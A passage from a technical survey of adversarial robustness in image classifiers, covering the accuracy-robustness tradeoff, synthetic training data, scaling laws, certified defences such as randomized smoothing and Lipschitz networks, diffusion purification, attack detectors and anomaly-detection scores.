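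They then proved that if the classes are far enough apart, some classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. Suppose every dog image is at least 54 steps from every cat image. If an attacker alters a dog image by eight steps, the result is still within eight steps of a dog image and at least 46 from any cat image, so the classifier labels it correctly.

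This answers the argument from the constructed task, where the classes overlap because normal distributions extend indefinitely in both directions and the first feature is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness results from current methods and is not inherent in image classification.

Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The ideal classifier needs to know every possible image of a dog, but a real one has only a few thousand examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, so very similar images from different classes might exist but be too rare to appear in the test sets. Their distance measure also records only the largest of the 3,072 differences between two images, and two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ greatly somewhere, even if both show dogs. Large distances between sampled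 photographs are therefore weak evidence that the classes themselves are far apart.

### Too little training data

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a network might need far more examples to learn it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed this with two classes centred on opposite points, θ and −θ. Each input has d coordinates and is the centre of its class plus random noise. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has size σ, which can be up to roughly the fourth root of d.

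A single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Its coordinates are mostly noise, but a classifier that uses them as weights sums the products of weight and input over all d coordinates, and the errors largely cancel. The errors don't cancel under attack, because the attacker can shift each input coordinate against the sign of its weight, whether that weight reflects signal or noise.

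A rough calculation gives the number of examples needed. Averaging n examples leaves an error of about σ/√n in each weight. If this error dominates, the attacker can shift the total score by about ε·d·σ/√n, while the correct class leads by about d. The correct class stays ahead only if n exceeds about ε²σ², which is ε²√d at the highest noise level. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With that many examples, simple averaging keeps the error rate below 1% even under attack, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict on this task.

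The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the task, as the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also emphasises. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second task, in which every feature is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but rounding each altered feature back to +1 or −1 removes the attacker's changes, so the extra examples are no longer needed. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why robustness came early for them and remains difficult for photographs.

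Networks trained on photographs show the expected large gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack but only 43.5% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified 99.8% of the training images and 83.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 100% and 93.8% for a standard network. Most of the lost accuracy therefore appears on images the network hasn't seen. Yang and colleagues reduced this loss with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES at β = 3, dropout raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 46.63% to 49.01%.

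Too little data cannot fully explain the loss of clean accuracy, though. When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on growing portions of several datasets, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on digits, but lowered it on the full datasets. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) makes a similar point in its title. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem concerns the data needed for robust accuracy, and doesn't show that clean accuracy must fall when data are short.

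*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a more encouraging result about robust self-training, in which a standard model labels extra images for the robust model to learn from. The paper proves that this removes the tradeoff in linear regression without noise. That setting is much simpler than a deep network, but the idea of adding many more examples led to the most successful remedy so far.

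### Synthetic images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and no more can be collected from the same source, but a diffusion model can generate more. It learns to remove noise from pictures, then starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a new picture appears. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated up to 50 million images and trained on batches that were about four-fifths synthetic. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, both in percent.

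| Dataset and network | No synthetic images | 1 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29 / 57.14 | 91.98 / 65.54 | 93.25 / 70.69 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5, WideResNet-70-16 | 90.90 / 74.50 | 94.47 / 81.16 | 95.54 / 84.86 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | 60.86 / 30.03 | 70.21 / 38.69 | 75.22 / 42.67 |
| House numbers, l-infinity 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.87 / 56.83 | 95.19 / 61.85 | 95.56 / 64.01 |

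On CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity budget, clean accuracy rose by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.6. The images account for only part of these gains. Other researchers trained the networks in the first column, and they trained their CIFAR networks for 200 rounds, compared with 2,000 for those in the last column. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, 20 million images and 2,400 rounds gave slightly better results than 50 million images and 1,600 rounds.

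The method works even though the CIFAR-10 generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. The likely reason is that synthetic images prevent robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training images under attack while getting worse on new ones. Wang, Pang and colleagues found that their generated images eliminated this problem.

Generated images help much more when the generator has also learned from real images outside the training set. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a generator trained on that dataset alone raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62% and robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. A generator trained on the full ImageNet collection raised them to 65.19% and 31.30%. An organisation with few images of its own might therefore gain little by generating more from them, unless it has a generator trained on a larger related collection.

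These results favour the data explanation. If clean accuracy depended mainly on patterns that an attacker could reverse, a change that made networks more robust should have lowered it, but it rose. The results don't show that enough images would eliminate the remaining loss.

### Scaling laws and the limit near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to find out how far more images and larger networks could go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

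L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows, the second shrinks as D grows, and E remains however large both become. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

The formula showed that the previous best network was too large for its training data. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with less than a third as many parameters on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.25% to 93.11%. The smaller network also takes less computation to run. Their largest run, on 300 million different synthetic images, produced the leaderboard model, which has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

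Further progress by the same route seems to require a huge amount of computation. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record model used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

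To see why accuracy should level off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the team and GPT-4 also classified the altered images. People were on average 25% less accurate on these than on the originals, although no colour value had changed by more than eight steps. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network.

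Without the 727 invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49%. If people correctly classified every image that the model did, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. The agreement is suggestive, but the study had only three human participants, all of them authors or their colleagues, and extrapolating over a billionfold increase in computation could introduce large errors.

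The invalid images also show that classes can be very close together even when the photographs in a dataset are far apart. Yang and colleagues found that photographs from different classes were at least 54 steps apart. Yet among the invalid images, changes of eight steps were enough to make people see some pictures as another class. A classifier that agrees with people about such a picture loses robust accuracy, because the benchmark keeps the original label.

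Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the attacks used in adversarial training also create invalid images, which teach the network, for example, to label something that looks like a frog as a horse. This could lower clean accuracy, though nobody has measured by how much.

The formula applies to one family of networks on CIFAR-10, and other designs may do better. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer has beaten the record WideResNet on both clean and robust accuracy. On larger photographs, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more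 data. But the attacks were masks, image corruptions and style changes, made without access to the model's parameters, so these figures may not carry over to AutoAttack.

### Training objectives from 2025 and 2026

A diffusion model has to learn a great deal about images in order to generate them, and using only the finished pictures wastes some of that. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, therefore also used the model's internal signals. While the classifier trains on an attacked image, the diffusion model processes the original with a little noise added. An extra term in the objective rewards the classifier for producing internal signals similar to the diffusion model's:

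L = L_AT − λ · similarity(classifier on the attacked image, diffusion model on the original)

L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, and λ is the weight of the new term. A small extra network translates between the two sets of signals during training. The finished classifier uses neither this network nor the diffusion model, so it takes no longer to run. Each table cell again gives clean and robust accuracy in percent.

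| Dataset and network | Synthetic images | Without the new term | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62 / 55.27 | 89.18 / 57.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 / 63.35 | 92.32 / 64.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 / 67.31 | 93.17 / 67.86 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35 / 71.31 | 95.13 / 72.03 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91 / 49.40 | 74.53 / 51.77 |
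| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 / 54.34 | 76.30 / 56.42 |

Both accuracies rise in every row. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rises by 4.6 points without synthetic images but by less than one point with 20 million or more, so the two techniques seem to supply much of the same information. On ImageNet, the new term still adds about two points to each accuracy when training also uses 4 million synthetic images.

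Huang and colleagues also tested whether any network trained on noisy images could serve as the guide. When they replaced the diffusion model with a classifier of similar design trained on noisy inputs, robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% they had started from. Learning to generate images evidently teaches a network something useful beyond what it learns from classifying them.

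Most other recent objectives change how training treats particular images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied images that a network classifies correctly but gets wrong under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these fragile images barely changed robust accuracy and, at a suitable setting, improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the remaining images greatly reduced robustness. Their method therefore uses a smaller attack budget for the fragile images. It also trains the network so that its output for a blend of two attacked versions of an image matches the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked versions.

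Compared with ordinary PGD training, this raised a small network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.92% to 83.69% and its robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. With a larger network, clean accuracy hardly changed (87.49% to 87.54%), and robust accuracy rose from 50.96% to 51.76%.

Between 2023 and 2026, such objectives raised clean and robust accuracy by less than a percentage point each, far less than researchers gained from synthetic images and longer training. Wang, Ye and colleagues compared several on another small network without synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, ReBAT, from 2023, had 82.09% clean and 50.72% robust accuracy. RPAT, from 2025, had 82.27% and 50.75%, and the 2026 method, built on ReBAT's code, had 82.76% and 51.65%.

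### Combining robust and standard training

Another approach accepts that a robust network makes more mistakes on clean images and adds a standard network to correct them. For each class, the system takes a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities:

p_mixed = (1 − w) · p_standard + w · p_robust

The robust network's weight, w, is at least one half. Suppose w is 0.8 and the robust network mistakes a clean picture of a dog for a cat, by 45% to 40%. If the standard network gives dog a probability of 99%, the weighted average favours dog.

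Even if an attacker makes the standard network 100% certain of a wrong class, it can't overturn the robust network's answer if the correct class leads there by more than (1 − w)/w, or 25 percentage points when w is 0.8. The method depends on the robust network keeping a wide lead under attack when it is right and having only a narrow lead when it is wrong. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) supports the first half of this condition with measurements on a TRADES network, whose probabilities didn't change sharply within the attack budget.

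MixedNUTS, which Bai, Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, averages the outputs of a robust network and a standard one. It first adjusts the robust network's scores with a formula that has three settings, which widens the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Neither network needs further training. On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues used a robust network that Wang, Pang and colleagues had trained on 50 million synthetic images. Mixing raised clean accuracy from 75.22% to 83.08% and lowered robust accuracy from 42.67% to 41.80%. The gap in clean accuracy to the best standard model fell from 20.9 points to 13.0.

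This is a good trade-off for an organisation that already has both networks, since it gains almost eight points on ordinary images and loses less than one under attack. An operator can also change w later, which adversarial training alone doesn't allow. But every input has to pass through both networks, so the method adds computation for as long as the system is in use.

Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced AdvProp in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020). It combines clean and adversarial training in a single network to raise clean accuracy. They thought that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy partly because of batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and spread over a batch of images. Attacked images produce signals with a different mean and spread from clean ones, so statistics shared between the two suit neither.

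AdvProp gives attacked images their own normalisation layers. Clean and attacked images share all other parameters, so the network can learn from both. After training, the developer discards the extra layers and keeps those fitted to clean images. With EfficientNet-B7, a large network, this raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 84.5% to 85.2%.

The attacked images act as difficult extra examples, much as they did in Tsipras and colleagues' experiments with little training data. But AdvProp changes the images only slightly, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* notes that AdvProp's developers tested only clean accuracy, so it is unclear whether the network became more robust. AdvProp shows that training on adversarial examples needn't lower clean accuracy, but an organisation that expects attacks cannot treat it as a defence.

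## Certified defences, input cleaning and attack detectors

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool but doesn't prove that any particular answer will withstand a better attack. Certified defences provide that proof by computing a certified radius for each input, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget.

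A certificate applies to the image that the system receives, so the operator needn't know whether anyone has altered it. If the certified radius is 0.5 and the original image lies within 0.5 of the received one, the network gives both the same answer. That answer may still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate for a confident mistake guarantees only that the network would make the same mistake on every nearby image.

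### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned an ordinary classifier into a certified one by adding random noise to its inputs. The smoothed classifier's answer is whichever class the original network gives most often to noisy copies of the image. To certify one image:

1. Make 100 copies and add fresh random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Classify the copies and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
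2. Make and classify another 100,000 noisy copies, and count how many receive the candidate class.
3. From that count, work out a probability p that is, with 99.9% confidence, no higher than the candidate's true probability.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate class and the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so a share p of the distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.99 this is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16 in l2 distance. An attacker could change every colour value in a CIFAR picture by about five steps on the 0–255 scale and stay within that radius.

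The added noise is far larger, moving each value by about 100 steps on average. The possible noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and a small alteration shifts the cloud without changing its shape. The overlap between the old and new clouds limits how far the candidate's share of the vote can fall. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any network, the worst case is a flat boundary between classes at right angles to the alteration. An alteration of size r then lowers the candidate's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, an alteration of 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the vote and one of 1.0 leaves at least 63%. At 1.16 the share may be down to 50%, and another class could win.

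The procedure needs 100,100 forward passes, while the undefended network needs one. On a single graphics card, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. *RRISE* (2026) reports over 1,500 hours of processor time for 50,000 ImageNet images, which is consistent with 110 seconds per image.

Using fewer copies saves time but shrinks the radius. If 99 out of 100 copies agree, we can only conclude that p is at least about 0.91, because a p well below 0.99 could easily produce that count by chance. With σ = 0.5, that certifies a radius of 0.67. If 99,000 out of 100,000 agree, the radius is only about 0.02 below the 1.16 that p = 0.99 would give. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

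An operator who wants the smoothed answer without a radius can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close, and each abstention interrupts the user much as a false alarm does. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000, but more copies take longer to process.

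Several groups have tried to speed up certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speedup, but certifying one photograph would still take about 11 seconds on the 2019 hardware. The method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network around each image, so its certificates are only as reliable as that approximation.

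Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy, because the network has to recognise very noisy pictures. A larger σ allows larger certified radii but destroys more detail. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the best setting for a radius of 0.5 had 67% clean accuracy, and the best for a radius of 3.0 had 44%.

The original method trained the classifier on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoided this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier classifies it. They reported the highest certified l2 accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their ImageNet classifier has 88.6% accuracy on its own. The diffusion model, which also has to process each copy, has 552 million parameters and is larger than the classifier.

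### Bounding the outputs directly

A network can also be certified in a single pass if its design or training limits how far its scores can move. Calculating the exact limit is impractical for ordinary networks of useful size, so certified training uses bounds that need less computation but may overstate this limit.

Interval bound propagation follows a range of values through the network. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, and an attacker can move each by 0.1. The centre of the output range is 0.7. Its half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, because the attacker will push a and b in opposite directions. The output must therefore lie between 0.4 and 1.0. In general, for a layer with weights W and offsets b, the centre μ and half-width r become:

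μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r

The next layer starts from these ranges. The calculation ends with a lower limit on the correct class's lead over each other class (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). If every limit is above zero, no permitted change to the input can alter the answer.

The ranges are often too wide because the method does not track how neurons are related. If two neurons both output a and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate over layers. Certified training therefore includes the worst-case bounds in the loss, which pushes the network towards weights that keep the ranges narrow but leaves it less freedom to fit the images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bounds as central to all recent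 leading methods of certified training. However, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) acknowledges that networks built around a Lipschitz constant perform best on CIFAR-10 at the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255.

The Lipschitz constant L is the most that a network's scores can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose the top score leads the next by M. In the l2 measure, the certified radius is

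R = M / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 appears because the attacker can lower one score while raising the other. If L is 1, a lead of 0.6 certifies a radius of about 0.42.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network, but for an ordinary network this bound is too large to give useful certificates. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network scored the top class 10.2 above the runner-up, but that lead disappeared within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

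The constraint also excludes some of the best designs. Transformer attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of older designs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaced attention with a fixed operation that shifts parts of the signal to neighbouring positions, which made it possible to train networks with up to two billion parameters. The table compares its best results with those of smoothing, with all radii in the l2 measure.

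| Method | Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.42 | 63.6 | 28.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
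| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57 | 37 |

On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues' network is 6.8 points less accurate on clean images than the best standard model. The gap is 32.5 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it is 34 points for the smaller radius and 50 for the larger. The CIFAR networks also trained on synthetic images. Without them, the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0%.

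At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, the smoothed network from 2019 beats the 2026 network by about 15 points on both measures, and later smoothing methods improved on the 2019 result. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, so their figures could be off by about four points. But the 2026 network returns its answer and certificate in one pass. Hu and colleagues also object that a smoothing certificate can be false, with a probability of up to 0.1%, but this seems a minor drawback compared with the computation smoothing requires.

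Certified accuracy is also lower than the accuracy that adversarially trained networks keep under attack. Wu and colleagues' transformer has 97.00% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86.06% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 0.5. The best certified accuracy at the closest radius in the table, 0.42, is 55.8%. Some of that difference may be robustness that the certified network has but that cannot be proved with the bounds.

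The certificates cover much less of the l-infinity threat model. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that an l2 certificate can be converted into an l-infinity one. But a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR picture has an l2 size of 1.74, four times the largest CIFAR radius in the table. Training directly for l-infinity certificates has had modest results. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) cites a 2020 classifier with certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255.

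A proof also depends on the program that computes it being correct. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found serious flaws in the published code for one Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though some of those digits had adversarial examples within that distance. A common way of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so if the program stops early, the estimate is too small and every certified radius is too large.

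### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Purification tries to remove an attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the same steps used to denoise each copy in smoothing: adding random noise, removing it with a diffusion model, and classifying the result. The added noise should swamp the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model should then remove both. Purification usually does this only once per image, so it lacks the vote over thousands of noisy copies that a certificate requires.

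Input cleaning is appealing because an organisation can put a purifier in front of an existing classifier without retraining it. However, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers seldom reverse an attacker's changes and mostly smooth them into a more uniform response. Purifiers can also remove details that the classifier needs, so accuracy on clean images usually falls.

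The delay depends on how gradually the diffusion model removes the noise. If the purifier adds noise up to level 100 of 1,000, removing it one level at a time takes 100 passes through the diffusion model before the classifier runs. At 10 milliseconds a pass, this adds a second to every request, even when nobody has altered the image. Removing the noise in a single step is much faster. *DiffSmooth* (2023) saves time in a related way for certified smoothing, replacing some of the slow denoising runs with several faster predictions on slight variations of a denoised image.

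Reported results for purification look strong at first. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) compares several earlier diffusion purifiers, with clean accuracies of 84.45% to 92.10% and robust accuracies of 64.73% to 81.56%. An early purifier by Nie and colleagues has 89.23% clean and 81.56% robust accuracy at one setting.

Such figures are difficult to trust because purifiers are unusually hard to test. Their random noise gives a different result on each run, and computing exact gradients through every denoising step takes a lot of computation. Testers who approximate the gradients may overestimate a purifier's robustness because their attack is weak. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later, more thorough tests found that the gains from diffusion models had been overestimated, with one test measuring their robust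 accuracy at 45.83%.

Under a different kind of attack on CIFAR-10, the same 2025 comparison reports only 21.56% robust accuracy for Nie and colleagues' method, with 95.42% clean accuracy. The clean accuracies show that the settings differ, so the gap between the two robust accuracies does not measure the effect of the stronger attack alone. Still, a buyer who had seen only the 81.56% figure would have expected far more protection than these other tests found.

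### Detectors of adversarial inputs

A system could refuse to classify an adversarial image instead of correcting it. Detectors built for this purpose usually look for statistical irregularities in a network's internal signals. Detecting attacks is harder than detecting inputs that are unusual but not malicious, because an attacker can design an image to fool both the detector and the classifier.

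Carlini and Wagner tested ten proposed detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found adversarial examples much harder to detect than earlier work had suggested. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who did not know which defence was in use. Before this, many researchers had assumed that recognising an attack would be easier than classifying the input correctly in spite of it.

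Tramèr gave a general reason to expect this. He called a detector robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or gives it the right class. (A detector that rejects everything fails because it rejects x.) From any such detector, he constructed a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose it receives an image z, which an attacker has made by altering x by at most ε/2:

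1. Run the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, return the class it gives.
2. If the detector rejects z, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return that image's class.
3. If the search finds nothing, guess.

Every image in the search is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so every image searched is within ε of x. The detector correctly classifies any image it accepts within that distance. The search always finds at least one accepted image, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. The classifier therefore always returns the right class for z. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's.

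Nobody could run the search. If ε is 8/255, each colour value in z can move by up to four steps either way, which gives nine possibilities. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 values, so there are 9³⁰⁷² images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. The classifier is still useful for checking published claims. A claim of 90% robust accuracy for a detector at 8/255 implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 could be built from that detector, with no further training data. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside data had about 79%.

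He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he added the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and subtracted the total from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which amounts to a claim of at least 56% robust accuracy. The best classifier at half the distance had a robust accuracy of 10%. Adding the rates can count the same image twice, so the claimed robust accuracies may have been higher than these totals suggest. The table gives examples, with all figures in percent except the budget.

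| Dataset and year of detector | Detector's budget | Detector's claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | l2, 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, 2018 | l-infinity, 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | l-infinity, 26/255 | 80 | 44 |
| ImageNet, 2017 | l-infinity, 10/255 | 76 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 66 | 79 |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, including the first four in the table, the papers claimed more than the best classifiers could achieve. None of the papers announced a breakthrough in robust classification. Most tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector. One paper claimed that its detector of altered digits missed at most 5% of attacks at a distance larger than the average gap between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At that distance, an attacker could often replace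 one genuine digit with another, leaving nothing abnormal to detect.

Tramèr acknowledges a gap in the argument. If unlimited computation made robust classification easy, a good detector would imply nothing surprising. He replies, citing a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues, that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation. Larger networks and synthetic images have since improved robust classifiers considerably, so some of his comparisons are out of date. But the strongest claims for detectors remain implausible. A detector with 81% robust accuracy at 20/255 implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255, and the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 73.71% at the easier budget of 8/255.

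Results for certified defences fit the theory closely, and their robust accuracy doesn't depend on which attacks a test uses. A certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. At half those budgets, a certified classifier from 2020 had similar robust accuracy, with 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently classified image within ε/2. This is practical with a certified classifier, because the detector can reject any image the classifier cannot certify. Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14. With rejection allowed, it would keep that 81.7% against changes twice as large, compared with 68.6% if it had to classify every image. But it would reject at least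 11% of ordinary images, all of which it would otherwise have classified correctly.

### How much protection to expect

Re-tests lowered the measured protection of some defences much more than others. The AutoAttack figures for adversarially trained networks have held up well, and Tramèr calls adversarial training the only defence without a proof that has remained credible over time. The signal-smoothing additions at the top of VanillaBench lost two to three points under adaptive attacks, enough to erase their advantage. One later estimate for purification was more than 35 points below the early results, and many detectors turned out to offer little protection.

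This record probably exaggerates how often defences fail, because researchers tend to re-test the ones with surprising results. It is still a reason to discount a new defence whose developers tested it only against existing attacks.

An organisation deciding whether to adopt a defence can measure most of the drawbacks itself. It can run a purifier on its own ordinary images and record the lost accuracy and added delay. But the benefit depends on attacks that it hasn't seen and that may not exist yet. If an undefended model gets every attacked image wrong, a purifier with 81.56% robust accuracy would correct about 82 answers in every hundred attacked images, while one with 45.83% would correct about 46, with the same delay and loss of clean accuracy in both cases.

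Certified accuracy gives a lower limit on the benefit if the code is correct and the attacker's changes to the input stay within the certified size. For a new purifier or detector without a certificate, the organisation would also have to pay specialists to attack it before relying on the published robust accuracy, and may reject the defence after those tests.

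## Anomaly detection and its false alarms

Detecting anomalies is easier than detecting deliberate attacks, and most anomaly detectors leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged. Their main drawback is false alarms, and it is hard to tell how many an operator would face from the figures that researchers usually report.

### Four scores for a fixed classifier

A classifier works in two stages. Most of the network turns the input into a list of numbers called features, h, and the last layer turns these into a score z for each class. The baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel flags an input when the largest softmax share, or maximum softmax probability, is low:

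MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so it discards their overall level. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 10, 2 and 1 for one image and 3, −5 and −6 for another. Both images get a share of 99.95% for the first class, although the second matches every class much less strongly. The energy score keeps this information:

S(x) = ln( e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K )

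Here K is the number of classes. The score is about 10 for the first image and 3 for the second, so a detector that flags scores below 5 would flag only the second.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. The developer computes the average features μ_c of each class c in the training set, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how the features vary and how they are related. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, scaled by that variation:

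D(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input that is 10 units from the class average in the first feature adds 100 to the score, while the same difference in the second adds only 1.

This method assumes that each class forms a roughly elliptical cluster. Nearest-neighbour distance makes no such assumption. It stores the features of the training inputs and measures how far a new input is from the k-th closest of them, h₍ₖ₎:

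Dₖ(x) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

With either distance, the detector flags inputs with high values. Setting k above 1 keeps a single odd training image from making a strange input look familiar.

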